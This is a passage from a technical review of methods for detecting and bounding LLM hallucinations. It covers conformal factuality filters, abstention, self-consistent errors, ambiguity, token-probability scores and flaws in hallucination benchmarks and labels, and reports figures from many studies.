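One of the mathematics problems was to evaluate $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. GPT-4 wrote that $i^{-25} = i$, when it is $-i$, and arrived at $3i$. The filter deleted that step and left the user with $i + i^{-25} + i$, which is correct but unfinished.

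Here the remaining steps still made sense, but in other solutions, deleting a step can remove what a later step depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the two expressions equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removes the errors later in the solution, but it also deletes the second expression for the slope. The next step still begins "Setting these equal", although only one expression is left.

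Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, coherent factuality. Each remaining step must follow from the steps kept before it, the problem itself and accepted background facts. Their filter works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution into steps, and GPT-4o maps which earlier steps each one depends on.
2. The system scores each step by how often it appears in five alternative solutions. One version also takes into account the scores of the steps that depend on it.
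3. The filter deletes the steps with poor scores, then every step that depends on a deleted one.
4. To set the threshold, the developer applies the same rank argument to labelled solutions, but now asks whether the whole remaining chain is sound.

A poor map of dependencies can make the filter delete more than it needs to, but the guarantee still holds if people judge the remaining chains directly. To save effort, the researchers set thresholds using labels that relied on the map, then tested the results against direct human judgments. On the MATH problems, the filter still met its targets, while the older filter missed them under the stricter standard.

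The new filter kept close to 80% of the steps when 90% of the solutions were coherent and factual, and nearly 90% when 85% were. The filtered solutions were also better starting points for another attempt. With a target error rate of 5%, asking the model to complete them reduced its error rate from 28% to 10%, while completing solutions from the older filter reduced it only to 26%.

Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, found that filters with hand-designed scores can delete up to 60% of the true claims at stricter target error rates, below 10%. They trained a simple model to combine several features of each claim into one score. With this score, the filter kept up to 141% more true claims on MATH, and up to 61% more on FELM, a collection of problems in reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The guarantee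 still holds after this training because the developer sets the final threshold on separate labelled examples.

GPT-4o struggled to map longer solutions with many steps, so the method may be less practical for them. People can also disagree about whether a step is obvious or needs a justification, and the guarantee depends on the quality of the labels.

### Withholding whole answers

Deleting claims helps little when the answer is a single claim, such as "2019". *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) instead had Gemini Pro either answer a question or abstain. The text-only version of the method sampled one answer at a temperature of 0 and ten more at 0.9. It then prompted the model to rate how similar each of the ten was to the first, and abstained if too few matched.

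To choose the minimum number of matches, they take the smallest one for which, on $n$ labelled questions,

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 in the numerator covers the case where the system also gets the new question wrong. With 100 labelled questions and a target of 10%, the rule allows at most nine wrong answers.

The target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so a system that answered only 100 of 1,000 questions and got them all wrong would meet a 10% target. The table shows results with the largest labelled sets: 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences (puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place) and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

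| Questions | Target | Answered wrongly | Abstained | Wrong among those answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 6.5% | 11% | 7.3% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 1.5% | 40% | 2.5% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 13.4% | 14% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 0% | 100% | – |

In the last row, the system met its target by answering no questions. Too many errors must have passed even when all ten repeats had to match, so Gemini Pro must have given a wrong answer and then matched it ten times on roughly a tenth of the labelled questions or more. A finer score, which estimates the number of matches from token probabilities, did better. With the same 10% target, the system answered about 35% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 7% of all questions.

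Most users would rather know how many of the answers they actually see are wrong, and this is the rate that Dong and Shinnou control. For each candidate threshold, they count the wrong answers among the $m$ labelled answers that the system would show. They then calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, such as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers shown}}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2m}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. They choose the threshold that shows the most answers while keeping this limit at or below the target.

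If 25 of 500 labelled answers (5%) are wrong and $\gamma$ is 5%, the limit is about 10.5%, so the threshold would narrowly miss a 10% target. A more exact formula in the same paper gives a limit of about 7%. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. A developer should follow the proof rather than the printed algorithm, because the proof fixes the list of candidate thresholds in advance and divides the accepted chance of failure among them, and the algorithm does neither.

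### What a provider can tell a user

Suppose a provider sets Mohri and Hashimoto's filter with 100 labelled prompts and a target error rate of 10%. It could then tell users:

> "For questions like those we used to set our filter, at least 90% of filtered answers, on average, contain only claims that our reference supports. This average is over both the questions and the sets of examples we might have used to set the filter."

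The provider can't shorten this guarantee to "this answer is 90% likely to be correct". The guarantee doesn't cover completeness, so even an empty answer counts as a success. The reference used to judge the answer may also be wrong.

The guarantee is an average over sets of examples, but a provider normally labels one set and keeps using it. If that set is unlucky, the threshold will be too lenient for as long as the provider uses it. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the resulting coverage, the share of cases in which the guarantee is met. With 100 examples and a 10% target, long-run coverage has a 45% chance of being below 90% and a 5.5% chance of being below 85%. With 1,000 examples, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

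Dong and Shinnou's method removes this particular average. A provider that uses it with a 5% chance of failure could say, "We are 95% confident that at most 10% of the answers we show to questions like these are wrong." This promise is more useful, but the 10% limit still applies to the average over questions.

Results can be very uneven even when the average over questions meets the target. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users ask about famous people and 100 ask about obscure ones. If every filtered answer about a famous person is free of errors and every one about an obscure person contains an error, then 90% of answers are error-free and the provider has kept its promise. But anyone who asks about an obscure person will be misled every time. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that results for a single user or subject can differ significantly from the target.

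This can happen because the standard method uses one threshold for all prompts, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes. No method can guarantee the same coverage for every question without further assumptions. A developer who has enough labelled examples of both famous and obscure people can set a separate threshold for each group, so that the 90% holds on average within each. Even then, a user who asks about one obscure person can't tell from the guarantee whether the answer is among the 90% or the other 10%.

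## How many errors does a model repeat consistently?

Self-consistent errors are wrong answers that a model repeats every time, so comparing its replies can't expose them. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, therefore argues that most current methods measure only whether a model is consistent with itself. Researchers still disagree about how common these errors are and whether they become more common as models improve.

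Their share limits how well any disagreement score can perform. A self-consistent error has a disagreement score of zero, so at best it ties with a right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If a share $s$ of all errors is self-consistent, then even a method that ranks every other error perfectly can't do better than

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-s)\times 1 + s\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\tfrac{s}{2}.$$

If 40% of errors are self-consistent, the AUROC limit is 0.80. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in the 2024 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, so by the same formula, all ten samples agreed on at most about 42% of the errors. The samples differed on at least about 58%, which supports the researchers' view that confabulations make up a major share of errors. But the models tested date from 2023, and the share may have changed since.

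### Counting self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. They took each model's answer at a temperature of 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more at 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning, judged by the two-way entailment test that semantic entropy uses.

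Larger models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors were self-consistent. The number of varying errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

The number of errors a model repeats consistently depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and one alternative with probability 0.1. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is then 21%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to about 0.99 and that chance rises to 83%. A detector that samples at a temperature of 1 would therefore get differing answers for some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent.

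They also tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using equal numbers of both kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two question sets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
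| Classifier on activations, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. A few of its scores are slightly above 0.5, probably because the test didn't use exactly the same samples as those used to define the errors. P(True), which is computed by asking the model whether its own answer is true, also did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed above chance, so a model can have some information about an error that it repeats every time. Even the classifier, which has access to the model's activations, was worse at telling right answers from these errors than from other errors.

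Self-consistent errors were often specific to one model. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made them, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This supports checking answers with a second model, but Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large and probably got many of those questions right. Newer models of more similar ability may share more errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than chance would predict on all three of its datasets.

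The share of errors that are self-consistent also differs between models of similar size. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three small open-weight models on questions about financial reports and resampled each answer eight times. Qwen3-8B was right 69.9% of the time, and 19% of all its answers were wrong but unanimous, which is nearly two thirds of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B was right 60.1% of the time, but 5% of its answers were wrong and unanimous, about one error in eight. A developer who switched from Llama to Qwen would get fewer wrong answers overall but many more that resampling can't catch. On a second set of financial questions, the three models gave unanimous wrong answers only 4% to 7% of the time.

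### Reasoning models and frontier models

None of the nine models that Tan and colleagues counted errors for reasons before it answers, and all are far behind current frontier models.

Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement on only 62% of entries, with 36% of those answers wrong, although the two models were about equally accurate overall. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the order of the options, so shuffling them between samples should expose errors caused by that order.

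GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and comparing it with one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two would also differ in their training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem with Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. He drew eight answers per problem and measured how likely two random wrong answers were to match. If $n$ answers to a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, this probability is

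$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If three of five wrong answers are the same and the other two are unique, $C$ is 6/20, or 0.3. It would be 1 if all five were the same.

Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average match rate rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong might be ones that tend to produce a particular mistake. To check this, Althoubi looked only at problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

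But reasoning also left far fewer errors to detect. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement between samples remained a useful signal, although its AUROC on the four benchmarks other than MATH-500 fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. For someone choosing a model, the gain in accuracy should easily outweigh this drop in AUROC.

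Figures in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) imply that at most 36% of GPT-5's errors and 57% of Claude Opus 4's errors on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, were self-consistent. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 of 1,037 questions, and taking the most common of five answers corrected 18 of them. GPT-5's answers to those 18 questions must have varied, so at most 10 of the 28 errors were self-consistent. For Claude Opus 4, voting corrected 13 of about 30 errors. The paper concludes that frontier models' errors are "deterministic and resistant to sampling-based correction", which these figures only partly support. That description fits the errors that remained after voting much better than the errors a user would see in a single answer.

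The LSAT results suggest that resampling can expose a good part of a model's errors even when the model is right 97% of the time. However, both models are more than a year old, and multiple-choice questions about arguments are a poor test of how models handle obscure facts.

When a model makes very few errors, mistakes in the answer key also start to matter. A model that knows the right answer will repeat it every time, so if the key is wrong, that answer looks like a self-consistent error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. In two, the answer was right but in a different format, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". In a third, the models gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram. Tan and colleagues' automatic grading was probably more reliable, since a manual review disagreed with only one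 of 300 marks.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model may repeat an error because it learned a falsehood in training. It can also be confidently wrong about a fact that it knows. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

1. They selected trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly every time they sampled it.
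2. They asked the same questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, which includes spelling mistakes, two students are taking a test on which a guess is better than no answer.
3. If the model now got the answer wrong, they measured its certainty in three ways, one of which was semantic entropy.

With the certainty threshold set where it best separated wrong answers from right ones, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it, depending on the model, the introduction and the measure. Models trained to follow instructions, as chat models are, were more confident in their errors. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the basic Mistral model and at least 0.9 in its instruction-tuned version.

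The two introductions produced confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by token probability, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The percentages cover only questions whose answers the model knew, and Simhi and colleagues chose introductions that cause errors, so the results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use. They do suggest that a user who doubts an answer in a long conversation could ask the question on its own in a new one and see whether the answer changes. Resampling the whole prompt repeats whatever misled the model, but by the study's design, these models answered correctly when they got the question without the introduction.

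Rewording a prompt won't expose every error, because some errors persist across different prompts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates these from random errors, and on three of its datasets the proportion of each depended heavily on the model. Some of the persistent errors came from flaws in the benchmark, such as a medical test that includes questions about images the model never receives.

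### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, a false claim becomes part of the text that the model continues. If a summary of Illingworth's paper states that poetry boosts memory by 27%, the next sentence may well describe how the researchers tested memory. That sentence would also be false, but because it fits the preceding text, the model is unlikely to show much uncertainty about it.

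*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured whether false claims cluster together in long answers from Qwen3 models with reasoning off. Claude searched the web to decide whether each claim had support. A claim that followed a false claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false as one that followed a true claim for the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely for the 8-billion-parameter model. To check whether harder topics could explain this pattern, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained.

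Semantic entropy was lower on false claims that directly followed other false claims than on the first in each run.

| Model | Entropy, first false claim | Entropy, later false claims | Number of first claims | Number of later claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
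| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

The drop was between 28% and 34% for every model. The models made 10,900 later false claims and 2,858 first ones, so the detector's signal was weakest on most of the errors. Much of that imbalance comes from the smallest model, which made six later false claims for each first one, compared with 2.2 for the largest model in the table. The table covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how many later ones a detector would miss. Finding that out would require comparing their entropy with that of true claims in similar positions.

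To explain the drop, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger reference model, usually a larger Qwen3. If the two models give a possible next token the probabilities $p_M$ and $p_O$, their disagreement about it is $\delta = \ln p_M - \ln p_O$. Averaged over the tokens that the smaller model might write,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\delta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta).$$

The first term is the squared average gap between the models. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is how much the gap varies from one possible token to another. Nobody can calculate either term from the smaller model's output alone. At the start of a false claim, the smaller model's uncertainty and both measures of disagreement rise together. The uncertainty then halves within one token, while the disagreement takes three to five.

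Chakrabarti also tested whether risk causes the later errors. When the disagreement became large, he adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average gap fixed. In six models from three families, this cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The experiment is good evidence of a cause, but the method isn't a practical remedy because it needs a stronger model running at every token, and anyone with access to that model could ask it the question directly.

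The paper's title overstates its findings. On these open-ended questions, Qwen3-32B's error rate rose by about 153% between the start and end of an answer, from 11% to roughly 28%. Qwen3-0.6B's error rate rose by 14%, from 63% to roughly 72%, so the larger model was still much more reliable at the end of its answers.

If the earlier text hides the later errors, a detector might do better by querying the model about each claim in a new conversation, without the preceding paragraphs. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors on these claims to future work.

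### Disagreement without an error

Correct replies can also differ. If someone asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" are all correct. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has a semantic entropy of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. That is higher than the 0.90 for the model that gave different years for Illingworth's paper, so any threshold that flags those years also flags these correct answers.

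Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no formula can solve this problem from the spread of answers alone. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives answer $i$, and $p^*_i$ the probability that an ideal answerer would give it. The model's total uncertainty then has two parts:

$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln\frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

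Suppose a model spreads its answers over $K$ possibilities. If the ideal answers have the same distribution, the model's ignorance is zero. If the only right answer is the one the model gives least often, that answer has a probability of at most $1/K$, so the model's ignorance is at least $\ln K$. The model's replies are the same in both cases, so any score based on them is also the same. When a question has only one right answer, the ambiguity term is zero and a wide spread does imply ignorance. Tomov and colleagues point out that researchers have tested detectors almost entirely on such questions.

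To test the effect, they took about 3,000 ambiguous questions, which have several right answers, and estimated the ideal spread of answers by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer with the subject. They then measured how often semantic entropy correctly identified which of two questions a model knew less about. This score can be read like an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Across six open-weight models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on the two sets of ambiguous questions. Classifiers on the models' activations and comparisons between three models also scored close to chance.

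These results can't be read directly as false alarms, because a model can be ignorant in this sense and still be right. A model that always answers "oxygen" is right every time, and most users would be happy with that answer, but it counts as ignorant under the formula because it never mentions heat or fuel. The proof matters more to users because it shows that a better disagreement formula can't fix the problem.

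Ambiguity can also hide errors. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when a question leaves out necessary information, models tend to settle on one interpretation and the uncertainty scores stay low. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the country. If a model always assumes an American court, it will answer 12, and a user in Scotland, where criminal juries have 15 members, will get a wrong answer with no warning.

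One remedy is to make the missing information explicit. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) has a model write several clarified versions of the question and answer each one. If the answers differ between versions but are stable within each, the question is ambiguous, and the app should ask the user what they meant. If the answers vary even within a version, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer. This would work for the jury question but not for the fire triangle question, which would still have several right answers after any clarification. For that question, a developer could ask for all the components at once and compare the lists.

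### When all the replies agree

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026) looked for a second signal to use when resampled replies all agree. Their paper, *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested 13 methods on seven sets of questions and tasks, some of them financial, using three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the hallucinations came from queries for which all the replies were grouped as having the same meaning, so their semantic entropy was zero.

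Not all of these were self-consistent errors. The researchers grouped replies by the similarity of numerical representations of their text, and two long summaries that differ in one figure can be nearly identical by that measure. The 99% comes from summaries of invented financial news, full of similar names and numbers. On these summaries, a score that uses the degree of similarity without grouping replies reached an AUROC of 0.750 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.492 for semantic entropy. The replies evidently differed in ways that the grouping step hid.

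For cases where the replies really do agree, Pawar and colleagues use token probabilities. Their TopK score for $N$ replies is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar{\ell}_i),$$

where $H_i$ is the average entropy over the most likely candidates for each token in reply $i$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model actually wrote. The score is high if the model hesitated between tokens or was much more confident in some replies than in others. It needs no extra samples beyond those for semantic entropy. Another method, called Stacked, trains a simple classifier on both kinds of signal, for which somebody has to label answers first.

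The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4.

| Task | Semantic entropy | TopK | Stacked (one version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.611 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.516 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.678 |
| Long documents | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
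| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.802 |

TopK did better than semantic entropy on all seven tasks, and by a wide margin on three. Across all models and tasks, the best version of Stacked was within 0.05 of the leading method in 20 of 26 comparisons. The rankings are uncertain because the datasets are small; the set of long documents has only 30 items.

Token probabilities also miss some of the errors that semantic entropy misses. Among hallucinations with a single meaning group, 21% to 56% had a lower TopK score than the typical correct answer, depending on the dataset. An uninformative score would put about 50% below that level. TopK therefore reduces the blind spot by more than half on some tasks and not at all on others.

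The method also works only with APIs that return token probabilities, and reasoning may make those probabilities misleading. Althoubi combined six signals into one score and found that Qwen3-8B's confidence in the tokens of its final answer counted as evidence that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when it was on.

Tan and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no access to the original model's probabilities. They gave the question and answer to a second, open-weight model and trained a classifier on that model's activations. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors about science, a classifier that used only Llama 3.1 70B's activations reached an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for one that used Qwen's own. With a second model of only 3 billion parameters, the classifier still reached about 0.81. The second model processes the answer once and generates no text, so the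 check takes much less compute than drawing more samples. It should also work on answers from closed models if the developer has labelled examples to train the classifier on.

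## Do benchmark scores predict performance in use?

Most of the results so far are AUROCs. Someone using an app with a detector sees only whether it flagged an answer, and AUROC alone is not enough to work out how likely a flagged answer is to be wrong.

Take an AUROC of 0.79, the average for semantic entropy in the 2024 experiment. Turning it into flags requires a threshold and an assumption about how the scores spread out. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for wrong answers $d$ standard deviations higher. Then

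$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. An AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to $d \approx 1.14$. If the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of right answers, the threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average right answer and 0.14 above the average wrong one. The detector then catches about 44% of wrong answers.

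The table applies this detector to 1,000 answers from each of two services with different base rates.

| | 50 of 1,000 wrong | 400 of 1,000 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers flagged | 22 | 178 |
| Right answers flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 19% | 75% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 3.1% | 29% |

In the first service, a flagged answer is still about four times as likely to be right as wrong. The flag is a good reason to check the answer but a poor reason to discard it. A user who sees no flag learns very little, because the chance of an error falls only from 5% to 3.1%.

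In the second service, a flagged answer is probably wrong. But 29% of unflagged answers are wrong too, so the absence of a flag is not enough reason to trust an answer.

A better detector, with an AUROC of 0.90 and the same false-alarm rate, would catch 70% of errors, but only 27% of the answers it flagged in the first service would be wrong.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, and this can greatly change how many errors a detector catches. Suppose a detector gives a score of zero to every right answer and to the 42% of errors that the model repeats consistently, and a higher score to every other error. Its AUROC is also 0.79, but in the first service it could catch 29 of the 50 errors with no false alarms. A deployer therefore has to measure how many right and wrong answers the detector flags at the chosen threshold.

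### Labels based on shared words

To calculate an AUROC, researchers first have to mark each answer right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined a popular shortcut called ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $n$, the score is

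$$\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

In the study, an answer that scored below 0.3 counted as a hallucination. Suppose the reference answer for the date of Illingworth's paper is "in 2018". The wrong answer "in 2019" shares one word with it and scores 0.5, so it counts as correct. The correct answer "The paper by Illingworth and Jack about poetry and environmental change appeared in 2018" scores only 0.25, so it counts as a hallucination.

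To test how well such labels match human judgment, researchers had three annotators mark each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to real Google searches. The annotators confirmed only 40% of the errors that ROUGE-L flagged, compared with 74% of those that a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, flagged. Both methods found 96% of the errors that the annotators found. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

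They then tested detectors against both kinds of label. The table gives average AUROCs over three question sets. Perplexity uses the token probabilities of one answer, and Eigenscore uses the model's activations.

| Detector | Model | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Semantic entropy | Mistral 7B | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.715 | 0.725 |
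| Perplexity | Mistral 7B | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Eigenscore | Mistral 7B | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The paper's headline result is that AUROC fell by up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google searches, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers divided the drop by the lower score; dividing by the starting score gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because a useless detector scores 0.5 rather than 0. Measured from that baseline, perplexity's advantage fell by about three quarters.

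Semantic entropy was more stable than most of the other detectors, though its score fell by 0.07 on Mistral's answers. The problem doesn't affect the score of 0.79 from the 2024 experiment, in which GPT-4 marked the answers.

Much of the distortion comes from length. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L whether or not they were right, so a detector can look good under ROUGE-L labels simply because its score rises with length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. In one test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without adding content, raised an AUROC on the Google searches from 0.852 to 0.964.

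Length also predicted errors when the judge model supplied the labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With five example answers in the prompt, semantic entropy scored 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral. The best length measure scored 0.751 for Llama (how much length varied between ten replies) and 0.713 for Mistral (their average length). Comparing the meanings of the replies therefore improved the score by only about 0.02 over measuring their length.

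Answer length would probably be a worse guide in an ordinary app, where it depends mostly on what the user asked for, but it is still a useful baseline. Before paying for ten extra replies per question, a developer should confirm that the detector detects errors better than a word count does on the same answers.

The study also treated refusals as hallucinations, so flagging "I don't know" counted as a correct detection, even though users hardly need a warning about that answer.

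### Benchmarks that give away the answer

Some benchmarks supply prewritten right and wrong answers, which can differ in wording as well as in truth. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors, most of which use a model's activations, on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer.

A control measured only how similar the wording of the two answers was. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of general questions, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The control needs the correct answer, so it isn't usable as a detector, but it shows that a method could score well on these datasets by picking up on wording.

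In their more convincing test, they kept the HaluEval questions but had the model write its own answers. The AUROC of their own detector, a classifier trained on activations, fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

SelfCheckGPT, the resampling method for passages, did badly throughout. For Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.56 on all six datasets. But the test doesn't suit the method, which compares an answer with new answers from the same model. In at least four of the datasets, the original answers didn't come from the model that generated the new ones, so a mismatch may only reflect the difference in source.

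The results for RAGTruth, a set of tasks with source documents, support the same conclusion. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no detector scored above 0.57 on it, although their table lists one at 0.78. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own answers to RAGTruth's tasks, and SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.61 and 0.71. The two studies used different models, so the difference in who wrote the answers may not explain the whole gap. The *OpenHalDet* set-up is closer to real use, where a detector checks answers that the model has just written.

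### Twenty-four methods on the same questions

Studies use different models, prompts and labels, so their AUROCs are hard to compare. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods under shared conditions on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Their four question sets were trivia, questions that combine several facts, conversations about a passage, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The first three required free-form answers, which GPT-5.1 marked. For methods that resample, they generally drew five replies.

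The table shows the range of average scores within each family on the free-answer questions.

| Family | Methods | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, one reply | 4 | 0.70–0.77 | 0.14–0.25 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over five replies | 4 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Disagreement among replies | 11 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Comparison of written reasoning | 2 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.19–0.28 |
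| Discussion between several agents | 2 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Hybrids of several signals | 3 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.13–0.17 |

The first two rows cover the same four methods. The table omits two other methods, which Wang and Zhang tested only on multiple-choice questions. The calibration errors for disagreement are only a rough guide, because many of those scores aren't probabilities and the researchers had to convert them.

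Asking the model to state its confidence worked surprisingly well. The best prompt asked for several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. It scored 0.771 with a single reply, slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples, which scored 0.761. Averaging the stated confidence over five replies raised the score to 0.825 and gave the lowest calibration error, 0.086.

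SteerConf had the highest average AUROC, 0.826. It asks the model for its confidence under prompts that encourage more or less caution, then checks how stable the number is. Among the disagreement methods, those that used entailment generally did better than those that used a general similarity score, which can be high even when two answers give different dates.

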